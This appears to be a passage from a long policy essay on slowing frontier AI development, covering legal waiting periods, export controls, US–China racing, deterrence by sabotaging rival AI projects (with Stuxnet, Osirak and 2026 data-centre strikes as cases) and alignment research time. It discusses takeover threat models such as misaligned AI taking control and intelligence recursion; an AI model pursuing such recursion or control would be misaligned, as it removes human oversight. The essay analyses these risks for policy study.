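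The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. It describes AI's role in AI research as a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building a successor with no human involved. To keep labs from reaching that last step, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially, and could stop training runs to enforce the capability thresholds he wants. In September he had also considered capping the computing power that labs use for capabilities research. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains that he now prefers thresholds because they reward making models safer.

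Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capabilities research, though its safety and security teams can use it. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. The company describes these measures as experiments, which leaves it free to drop them.

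OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It gives no waiting period and no means of enforcement. This makes it a weaker answer to competitive pressure than Amodei's proposal, because a lab that fears being overtaken needs to know that its rivals face the same limits.

### Why the plan depends on a lead

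Amodei doesn't want a pause, and he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In his September essay he argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He says Chinese labs would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. That is plausible, but after the summer's incidents at American labs, the difference in care looks like one of degree.

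Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and he wants an extra 12 to 24 months. A 12-month lead would only just cover a 12-month delay, leaving the United States level with China. Any longer delay would require a larger lead or slower Chinese progress.

Export controls on advanced chips are supposed to provide both. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025. In a policy paper on the contest up to 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and credits export controls with defending the democracies' advantage in it. Amodei backs three bills to tighten the controls, as does Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

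However, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that smuggling and loopholes in the export controls appeared to have let out vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology. Chinese labs also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This saves some of the computing power they would have needed to make the same discoveries themselves. According to Anthropic's paper, quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*, Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones through loopholes and large-scale distillation.

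Distillation has an odd consequence for pacing. If China advances partly by copying American models, an American slowdown gives it less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count this as a benefit of slowing down at home. Suppose every month of American delay also delays China by a fraction *f* of a month. A lead of *L* months then lasts through a slowdown of

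*L* / (1 − *f*)

months. With a six-month lead and no copying, the United States can slow by six months before China catches up. If *f* is one-half, it can slow by twelve. *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could set the pace alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. That amounts to betting that *f* is close to 1.

Nobody has measured *f*. Blocking distillation would lower it, because the progress China still made would depend less on American labs. China would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would also slow it less, so the two effects partly cancel. Anyone who wants to block distillation and also expects China to slow down whenever America does is probably counting the same advantage twice.

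Leavy (2026) makes the hawkish objection in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection would be fair if the slowdown lasted longer than the US lead over China, which Amodei rules out unless China slows too. It is less fair to a slowdown that stays within the lead, although the size of the lead would be hard to judge, and a mistake might not become clear until too late.

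### Whether protecting a lead is also racing

*Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if it makes decisions about AI primarily to reach AGI before others. Its two priorities are to avoid anything that slows its own labs and to slow its competitors' labs. Amodei rejects the first priority but keeps the second, so his plan only partly fits this definition.

The article argues that racing isn't in the interest even of the likely winner. It lists five dangers that a race would increase:

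- misaligned AI taking control;
- a person or group using well-aligned AI to dominate everyone else;
- preventive war;
- a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse;
- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, because competition punishes anyone who keeps humans in charge.

These five dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. Small increases in each also add up. To use invented numbers, if each danger had an independent 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. If racing doubled each to 4%, it would be about 18%. A government that considers only the danger it finds most likely will therefore underestimate the risk of hurrying.

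The article itself gives the best reply to its argument, which is that slowing AI could also slow alignment research, because researchers need advanced models both to study and to use as research assistants. Amodei himself held this view in 2023. The objection is weaker once models are good enough to be worth a year or two of study, and weaker still if safety teams can keep using the newest models while a lab holds back its capabilities work.

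Amodei's insistence on a lead carries a greater risk of preventive war. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he points out that an overwhelming American lead might convince China that its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. A six-month lead may be too short for much safety work, while a lead of several years might provoke an attack that ends it. *The Compute Coalition* tries to avoid the worst of this by proposing to shift relative progress towards democracies without speeding up progress overall. That would ease the time pressure, but China would still see itself falling behind.

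Others doubt that a leading company can be trusted to design the rules for slowing AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he remarks that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to supervisors under the threat of serious government penalties. The November essay partly answers this criticism by calling for an agency that could stop a training run. Until Congress creates one, the evaluators can report their findings but can't make anyone slow down.

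Amodei calls the spread of careful practices from lab to lab a "race to the top". Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run this second race, and so draws its competitors into both. Amodei concedes that a company that isn't in the lead can still spread careful practices this way, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead over other American labs and lose only part of its influence on them.

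### Whether the waits are long enough

Some critics accept that speed is the problem and think Amodei has done little about it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic will be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of models, and that capabilities stand still during each 14-day wait. The waits Anthropic has promised would then delay the disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car.

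The same calculation is kinder to the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. With the simple model's baseline figures, it gives:

| Wait after each model | Total delay over six models | Extra alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | about 28 units |
| 60 days | 360 days | about 118 units |
| 90 days | 540 days | about 178 units |

The legal version would therefore add roughly the year or more that Amodei hopes for, while Anthropic's own version adds less than three months. Both figures are too high, because people and older models would continue capabilities research during each wait, and Häggström thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

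Waiting would also give safety researchers better AI assistance than capabilities researchers, a benefit his calculation leaves out. With time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, a 14-day head start gives safety teams models with a horizon about 9% longer on average, which is hardly worth having. Lifland and colleagues suggest that labs automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If safety teams were exempt from that rule, their models would have a time horizon more than five times as long as that of the models capabilities researchers use.

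Häggström objects above all to Amodei's condition that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only with assurance that OpenAI and others will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, unconditionally. Whether that would help depends on how close the other labs are. If competitors are a few months behind, a 90-day wait after every model would soon lose Anthropic the lead without adding much time for alignment research. That is a reason to doubt the benefit of waiting without the others, but it doesn't show that 14 days is enough.

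### Whether China is in the same race

All of this assumes that China would keep going if America slowed down. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, because of industry constraints and government policy. Kyle Chan, who wrote it, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about achieving AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about several other contests, including model efficiency. China's "AI Plus" programme aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, similarly contrasts an American bet on ever-larger models with a Chinese plan to spread AI through industry.

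Spending supports this reading. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings. The biggest American technology companies will together spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. But Chinese labs' lower spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because export controls and a shortage of capital limit what they can buy.

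CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagrees about China's goal. It accepts that China is ahead in putting AI to use across society, but finds that China has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China is funding several routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired designs and AI in robots. Both accounts can be true if AGI is one of several Chinese priorities but not the one that determines how fast China develops AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly doubted that the US and China had started a race to AGI, and warned that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

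China's behavior matters more for the alignment window than its goals. A country that doesn't care about AGI can still stay only half a year behind by copying. It could also take the lead without speeding up, if American labs slowed down for long enough. But a China that mostly follows probably wouldn't speed up as soon as American labs slowed down, which makes a modest American slowdown safer than Washington assumes. The evidence supports this limited conclusion better than it supports the idea that China can be ignored.

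### How to tell whether a lead is buying safety

If a government protects its labs' lead with export controls, the labs might use that lead to slow down, but they could just as well take on the extra customers and go faster. Lifland and colleagues propose rules that auditors could check. Labs might have to devote at least 25% of their computing power to safety research and 70% to serving outside customers, which would leave little for developing new capabilities. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so a lab that disguised capabilities work as safety would be giving it away to competitors. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether each project really was safety research. In the simple model, raising the alignment share from 10% to 25% yields 300 units in 12 months, more than the 240 from doubling the window.

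The pace of progress is another indicator. If labs are slowing down, the doubling time that METR measures should get longer. A lab might delay its releases while it continued training in private, so evaluators would have to test unreleased models too. The American lead should also shrink, unless China slows as well. If the lead grew while the doubling time stayed the same, that would mean export controls were holding China back without giving alignment researchers more time.

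By December 2026 there were some encouraging signs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety when it paused frontier training in August. Anthropic's transfer of staff is more informative than its 14-day wait, because the company is moving some of its most senior researchers off capabilities work. But neither company has published a verifiable figure for its alignment share, and a transfer to security does not necessarily increase alignment research. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model will also have gained no time if the company then uses extra chips to finish on the original date.

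## Whether a rival could detect and disable an AI project in time

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project deters the rival only if the rival believes sabotage would work. The saboteur would have to recognise a dangerous project, act before the project succeeded, and do damage that took a long time to repair.

### What a rival can see

Computing power is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction. The largest sites draw gigawatts of electricity, and the best chips come from a few suppliers whose sales foreign agencies can try to track. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centres as costly to conceal. Because these signs appear early, a rival has more than a year's notice of a data centre that takes 18 months to build.

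The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that computing power, chips and data centres reveal too little about how close a country is to superintelligence. Progress may depend as much on new algorithms, new network designs and ways of learning from less data, which satellites can't photograph. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The episode is good evidence that outsiders misjudge efficiency. It is weaker evidence that a lab could get far ahead without anyone noticing, because DeepSeek was catching up with a frontier that others had already reached.

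A lab's internal use of its models is even harder to observe. MAIM's proposed red line is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors. A lab could begin this on chips it already owns, and from outside, the data centre may look much like one serving customers. METR needed unusually deep access to estimate how much research had accelerated at Anthropic, and could still give only a wide range.

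Arnold describes two mistakes that could follow. American agencies might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was close to superintelligence and sabotage what was really a nationwide cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new network design and do nothing until China had won. Without better information, an agency can make one of these mistakes less often only by making the other more often.

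As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency watches 200 large AI projects over the years, and 10 of them are recursions. It recognises 80% of the recursions and wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary projects, so it raises 8 correct alarms and 19 false ones. If a government attacked on every alarm, about 70% of its attacks would hit harmless projects, and it would still miss a fifth of the dangerous ones.

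Spies inside the labs could improve these odds, and Arnold thinks China may have the easier job. It has to watch at least a dozen American labs, but their security is lax. Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own people. Many of these labs publish their models, which helps American analysts, but a published model doesn't reveal what its developer is doing now. If foreign states do steal model weights from American labs, as insiders told Harris and Harris, their spies can probably also find out whether people still direct the research. China might therefore spot an American recursion sooner than the United States would spot a Chinese one.

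Arnold points out that access good enough to check on a rival's progress would also let a spy steal its methods, so spying could speed up the race it is meant to restrain. Each side would also have reason to spread false information that understated its progress. An American lab that secured itself against theft would stop foreign analysts from monitoring its work, but MAIM depends on those analysts being reassured by what they see.

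Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. David Abecassis argues in an essay for MIRI that this is circular, because a threat to punish recursion has little force until someone can detect recursion, and detecting it reliably may require those same inspections. He thinks a state would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and its rival would have reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any AI race dangerous, which is correct but doesn't resolve the circularity in MAIM. Spying might resolve it by providing enough evidence to make the first threats believable.

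Abecassis would prefer a much earlier red line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see a violation from outside and have plenty of time to respond. But this line would also cover much ordinary commercial AI and delay its benefits. A government would be threatening to attack something its rival considers normal business, which is harder to justify than stopping a recursion.

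### How long a recursion would last

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to last months to years, while Abecassis fears it could be over before anyone identifies it and responds. They attribute an estimate of "days to weeks" to him, but his essay gives no figure.

Suppose a rival needs three months to detect a recursion, one month to decide what to do and one month to act. Its response takes five months, which is fast enough to stop a recursion that takes 12 months but not one that takes two. A government that follows the escalation ladder might start with a mild attack, wait two months to see whether the other side stops, then take a month to decide on a stronger attack and another month to carry it out. Its response would take nine months in total.

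| Length of the recursion | One decisive attack (5 months) | A mild attack first (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months to spare | 3 months to spare |
| 6 months | 1 month to spare | 3 months too late |
| 2 months | 3 months too late | 7 months too late |

The gradual escalation that is supposed to keep Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) from turning into war works only if an AI's recursive self-improvement is fairly slow, because a government facing a faster process would have to skip the warnings.

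The length of a recursion depends on how far the research has to go and how much automation speeds it up. Suppose, again for illustration, that reaching superintelligence would take five years of ordinary progress from the point where recursion begins. A fivefold speed-up would shorten that to 12 months, and a thirtyfold speed-up to 2 months. A five-month response would be in time as long as the speed-up stayed below twelvefold.

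METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, with people still doing some of the work. Full automation would presumably raise it, but nobody has measured by how much. Hendrycks's example of 100,000 fast AI researchers implies about 220 times normal progress under the square-root rule used earlier, which would fit five years of work into about eight days. The example, which he uses to show why recursion is dangerous, therefore fits Abecassis's timing better than his own. However, running that many copies that fast would take an enormous number of chips and leave few for experiments. The early part of a recursion seems more likely to take months than days. The later part could go much faster, in which case a project would still look far from success when most of the time available to stop it had passed.

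Delaney also thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would leave China time to respond, and he considers an unexpected jump unlikely because AI has advanced fairly steadily. But he notes that a very fast recursion would catch China unawares, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead for China to fear. MAIM works best between these extremes, and the width of that range depends largely on how quickly rivals can detect and respond.

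Labs are automating their research in stages, and some talk openly about their plans, so a foreign government could do much of its watching and preparing before the research runs without people. If it had already spent three months on detection and one on deciding, it could act within a two-month recursion. But it would have decided to attack based on a forecast. The resulting temptation, which Arnold describes, is that of preventive war with a much shorter deadline. A frightened government can wait for better evidence or attack now, and if it thinks its rival is making the same calculation, it may attack first to avoid being the target.

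### Stuxnet and the limits of covert sabotage

An attack that comes in time must also do lasting damage. The best-known case of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that disrupted uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Warrick reports in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that United Nations inspectors' surveillance cameras showed Iran dismantling more than 10% of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges over six months from late 2009. Hundreds of new ones then arrived, although sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment. The inspectors' next report was expected to find that production had held steady or risen slightly over the year.

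Steady production doesn't prove that the attack achieved nothing, because Iran might have expanded faster without it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks nuclear programmes, concluded in 2010 that Stuxnet failed if its purpose was to destroy all the centrifuges, but may have succeeded for a while if the purpose was to break a limited number and stay hidden. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and suggests that the attack may on balance have benefited Iran. None of these accounts supports the claim that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by years.

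Jon Lindsay, who also studied the case, thinks the complexity of such weapons makes cyberattack harder, and defence more feasible, than people usually assume. That difficulty affects the timing of an attack as well as the damage it does. In the timing example, a government could act within a month only if it had prepared long before, and the target might have changed its systems in the meantime.

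Abecassis thinks an AI project would recover from covert sabotage even more easily than Natanz did. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a version saved before the trouble began. They would lose the work done since then, plus the time it took to find the fault. Malware that destroyed hardware would have to work on many kinds of equipment run by different operators, who could switch the machines off once they noticed. But while Iran replaced its centrifuges despite sanctions, nobody could quickly replace a large number of advanced chips if the few factories that make them couldn't deliver.

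As Delaney suggests, covert sabotage might do more harm by making developers doubt their models than by damaging them. A lab could restore a saved version of a model in a day and still spend weeks working out whether to trust it. The Stuxnet case can't be used to estimate how long that kind of delay would last.

### What the Osirak raid did to Iraq's programme

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of two French-built research reactors at Osirak, in Iraq, before it began operating. Supporters of preventive strikes often cite the attack as a success, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

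Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* argues that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. French technicians worked there continuously and international inspectors visited, and either would probably have noticed an attempt to divert material. France could then have cut off the fuel. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist from imprisonment to work on a bomb, and the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It was also hidden from inspectors.

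Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best available, takes this as proof that the raid worked. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a route it couldn't master in time. Reiter replies that Iraq had made more progress with uranium than Tamsett allows, and that unsolved weapon design problems would probably have kept it from having a bomb by 1991 even with the reactor.

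Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses later Iraqi sources to reach a verdict between the two. It concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a weapon to 1979, before the raid, so the two scholars disagree about whether the raid started the weapons effort or only intensified it, but they agree that it strengthened Iraq's resolve. The Modern War Institute at West Point treats the raid as an example of the "preventive war paradox", in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

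Israel's estimate of how much plutonium the reactor could make each year was eight times the CIA's, even though the two governments were friendly and were assessing a single known building that foreign engineers had designed and staffed. Estimates of a secret AI project would probably differ by more.

Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target is. A country in the early stages of research may find rebuilding too costly or fail to find a willing supplier. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to try. The United States and China are both advanced in AI. If a strike destroyed a data centre, the targeted country would still have its researchers, its knowledge of how to train models, and any copies of the models stored elsewhere. The strike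 might also persuade the targeted government to turn a partly visible effort into a larger, hidden one, as Saddam did.

Iraq never got its reactor back, because France declined to rebuild it. The equivalent in AI would be a chip supplier refusing to replace what an attack destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that powerful states could block chip supplies for months or years therefore matters more to their case than how vulnerable any building is. Dependence on chip supplies also makes the threat unequal, because American export controls already limit China's access to the best chips. China would probably take longer than the United States to recover from the same loss.

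### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

Until 2026 nobody had much evidence of how a large commercial data centre recovers from a military attack. On 1 March that year, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

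At the end of April, Amazon expected to take several months to restore its operations in the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). But by mid-September, AWS could not recover data held only in one of its three availability zones in the Emirates, and its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Availability zones are groups of data centres with separate power and network connections, so that a fault in one should leave the others running. AWS was replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* noted that it gave no date for recovery.

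The damage therefore lasted at least six and a half months, about as long as the American lead over China in AI. An attack that stopped all work at the leading lab for that long could erase the lead.

But AWS said that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. An AI project's delay should likewise be measured by when its work resumes, which may be much sooner than when the original building reopens. A lab that kept copies of its model weights elsewhere would lose little information, but finding somewhere to run them could be slow. Haranas quotes an AWS partner who stressed how scarce computing capacity for AI is, and Brookings describes training clusters as costly and slow to rebuild. A lab that has lost a hundred thousand advanced chips can't replace them in another region within days, as a business that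 needs a few ordinary servers can.

Money would be a smaller obstacle. Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and a data centre campus it announced in Louisiana will cost $6 billion, less than 3% of that. A company of this size could afford to replace several large sites if it could get the chips, power and construction crews.

The strikes are a poor guide to whether the United States or China would dare to attack the other, because Iran was already at war and hit sites in third countries. An attack on the American or Chinese mainland would carry far greater risks. The strikes do show that a weaker military power can use drones to put commercial data centres out of action for months, which supports MAIM's claim that such sites are vulnerable. They also seem to have encouraged the kind of fortification that states are supposed to avoid under MAIM, since the Emirates were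 considering underground data centres by September. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably protect data centres against disruption of the power supply or sustained attacks by cheap drones.

### A project spread over many sites

Natanz and Osirak were single facilities, while the AWS strikes affected a small part of a worldwide network. A frontier project could fall anywhere between these cases. If it trains its main model at one enormous site, an attacker has an obvious target, but if it can move the work among sites, the attacker has to disable most of them at about the same time.

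Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each site. A project with one site has a 20% chance of escaping untouched. If the project divides its chips among ten sites and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is about 11%. On average, the project loses 80% of its chips in both cases. Dispersal makes the project much less likely to lose everything, but also very unlikely to lose nothing. A government that wants to keep some research going should therefore prefer ten sites, though dispersal may not matter to an attacker that only wants to slow the project down.

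However, the sites may not fail independently. Availability zones are supposed to protect customers from the loss of one site, but the Iranian strikes hit several at once. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this defeated standard backup arrangements. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand. Ten sites that share a power grid, region or software are less safe than the calculation implies. Sites on different continents are safer, but Brookings warns that foreign sites carry risks too, including unstable neighbours and pressure from the host government.

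Recovery also depends on how fast the project was growing. Suppose that its stock of chips doubles every year and that deliveries continue on schedule after an attack destroys a fraction *d* of the stock. The project gets back to its old level after

12 × log₂(1 + *d*) months.

If an AI project that doubles its chips every year loses 11% of them, the share of centrifuges that Abecassis says Stuxnet affected, it recovers in less than two months. Recovering from the loss of half takes seven months. Recovering from the loss of all of them takes a year, because the project was already going to receive as many chips in the next year as it had before the loss.

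These figures understate the delay to the project, since the new chips need buildings and power that an attack may also have destroyed. They also leave out what the project would have achieved with the lost chips, and any interruption of deliveries adds directly to the delay. Even so, they suggest that sabotage would delay a fast-growing industry by only months unless the attacker can also cut off its supplies. Repeated attacks could extend the delay, but the risk of war would rise with each one.

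In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He hadn't yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he acknowledges the sample is small. The players may also have underestimated how hard it is to keep a damaged project running. If the games are realistic, sabotage can slow AI development, but Hendrycks and Khoja have less reason to expect that fear of sabotage would make a state stop.

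### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is how long a frontier lab would take to resume work at its old pace after losing a major site. Amazon's eventual recovery in the Gulf will provide part of the answer, especially if the company reports separately when customers resumed work and when it replaced the lost capacity. A lab could learn more by switching off its largest training site in a drill, without warning its researchers, and measuring how much work the remaining sites could take over. Recovery within a few weeks would be strong evidence against MAIM, while a recovery that took a year or more would support it, at least for attacks that a government would be willing to carry out.

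Better evidence on the speed of AI-driven research would narrow the dispute about timing. METR could repeat its assessment of Anthropic as the company automates more of its work, and extend it to other labs. Researchers could also apply ten or a hundred times as much AI labour to improving a training method, using the same number of chips, and measure how much faster progress becomes. If progress sped up only slightly, recursive self-improvement limited by experiments would probably last long enough for a rival to notice. If it sped up thirtyfold, a government that needed five months to respond would be too late on the assumptions used above.

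Detection is the easiest part to test without risking a conflict. An intelligence agency could ask analysts who see only outside information to estimate how much AI had accelerated research at several American labs, and compare their estimates with assessments made inside the labs. The test should include labs whose progress had not accelerated, because frequent false alarms would damage MAIM as much as frequent misses. The agency would probably keep the results secret, although a rival would be more likely to believe the threat if it knew the analysts had done well.

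## Whether a forced slowdown would produce more alignment research

If deterrence works, the United States and China would each keep its AI below the level at which the other would attack, and neither would start an intelligence recursion. Alignment researchers would have more time but might not get more done, because the threats that cause the slowdown can also leave them with fewer chips and make their results harder to trust.

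### Break-even points

In the simple model used so far, a 12-month window yields 120 units of alignment work. Suppose a forced slowdown stretches the window to 30 months but cuts AI research labour from 100 units a month to 60, because saboteurs destroy some chips and protecting the rest takes up staff and computing power. If 10% of that labour still goes to alignment, the slowdown yields 30 × 60 × 10%, or 180 units, 50% more than the baseline. If the share falls to 5%, the slowdown yields 90 units, 25% less than the baseline.

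A slowdown of *M* months with an alignment share of *s* matches the baseline when

*M* × 60 × *s* = 120, or *M* = 2 / *s*.

It therefore breaks even at 20 months with a 10% share and at 40 months with a 5% share.

| Length at 60 units of labour a month | Work at a 10% share | Work at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 72 | 36 |
| 20 months | 120 | 60 |
| 30 months | 180 | 90 |
| 40 months | 240 | 120 |
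| 120 months | 720 | 360 |

Hendrycks and Khoja hope for "some years" of delay, which could be more or less than 40 months. Proposals for much longer slowdowns tend to depend on countries agreeing to them. Greenblatt's most ambitious plan allows ten years and needs strong international cooperation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A ten-year slowdown would triple the baseline even at a 5% share.

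The break-even points make a slowdown look better than it is, because the model holds AI constant during the baseline window. If effective labour doubled every four months, an ordinary 12-month window would yield 280 units. A slowdown that froze AI at its opening level would yield only 180 units in 30 months and would need almost 47 months to reach 280. Carlsmith notes the same effect in *AI for AI safety*, where holding capability back also stalls the feedback loop in which better AI does better safety work. However, when a slowdown starts can matter more than how long it lasts. If the freeze came later, at the level AI reached in the last four months of the ordinary window, 30 months would yield 720 units.

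### Where the labour would go

The share of labour spent on alignment could also change a great deal. Suppose a lab spends 50 units of labour a month on products, 40 on capabilities and 10 on alignment, then loses 40 units a month to sabotage and protection. If it stops capability research and divides the remaining 60 units equally between products and alignment, a 30-month slowdown yields 900 units of alignment work. If it instead keeps all 50 units on products and divides the other 10 between capabilities and alignment in the old 4:1 ratio, alignment gets 2 units a month, or 60 over the slowdown.

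A rival that threatens sabotage has no particular reason to care which of these the lab chooses. Carlsmith treats too little time and too little investment as separate ways for automated alignment research to fail, and deterrence addresses only the lack of time. A government that wants more alignment research would also have to order it or pay for it. This might be easier during a slowdown, since labs that can't race on capability lose less by working on safety. But a government that slowed down out of fear of China rather than misalignment might not try.

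Deterrence also gives labs a weaker reason to finish alignment research than a good system of restraint would. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that such a system needs a way to approve the next stage of development once it is safe enough. A lab could then help its case for approval by solving an alignment problem. Under MAIM, solving the problem doesn't remove the threat of sabotage, because a rival would fear even a superintelligence that its owner controls. The rival might even want the research to fail, if it were sure that nobody would build superintelligence without it. The jointly supervised recursion that MAIM's proponents hope for would give the research a purpose, but states would have to agree on it first.

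### Where the limit must sit

A limit on AI capability has to be high enough for AI to help with alignment research and low enough to prevent a catastrophe. If states stop capability growth too early, human researchers, who are few and slow, will have to do most of the research in the extra time. Stopping too late would leave researchers working with systems that could already overpower people.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what they estimate went into DeepSeek's R1. They want to stop before AI can automate AI research, and accept that this mostly rules out automated alignment research too. In their view, early human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence,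 and may be neither aligned nor controllable themselves. They concede that a very cautious attempt to automate alignment research might work, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

Their treaty would let people keep using existing models, which are more useful for alignment now than when the treaty was written. A ban on larger training runs in late 2026 would leave labs with AI agents that already beat experienced researchers at reducing faults that public benchmarks measure, but labs might not have any that could do the conceptual work.

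*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for pausing much later. A responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months would keep improving its AI until the system could, if aligned, take over both AI research and safety work from people. The company would then pause and spend most of its lead on making the system trustworthy. It would accept some risk of losing control before the pause. According to the summary, going further would probably bring little benefit, because people would have to hold a smarter system back until they understood its research.

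This plan fits badly with deterrence. The company would pause once it had an AI that could automate AI research, and from that day a rival would expect a recursion to be possible. MAIM's proposed red line forbids carrying out a recursion, so a lab could in principle own such a system and use it only for alignment. But the rival would have to believe that the lab was doing so, and would have little time to react if it wasn't.

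In a reply to a commenter, Carlsmith thought it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If it is, AI could become capable of recursive self-improvement before it could help much with the harder parts of alignment, and then no limit on AI capabilities would be both useful and safe. MIRI points out that deterrence already assumes there is a level of progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. A forced slowdown helps alignment only if AI can also do useful research below that level.

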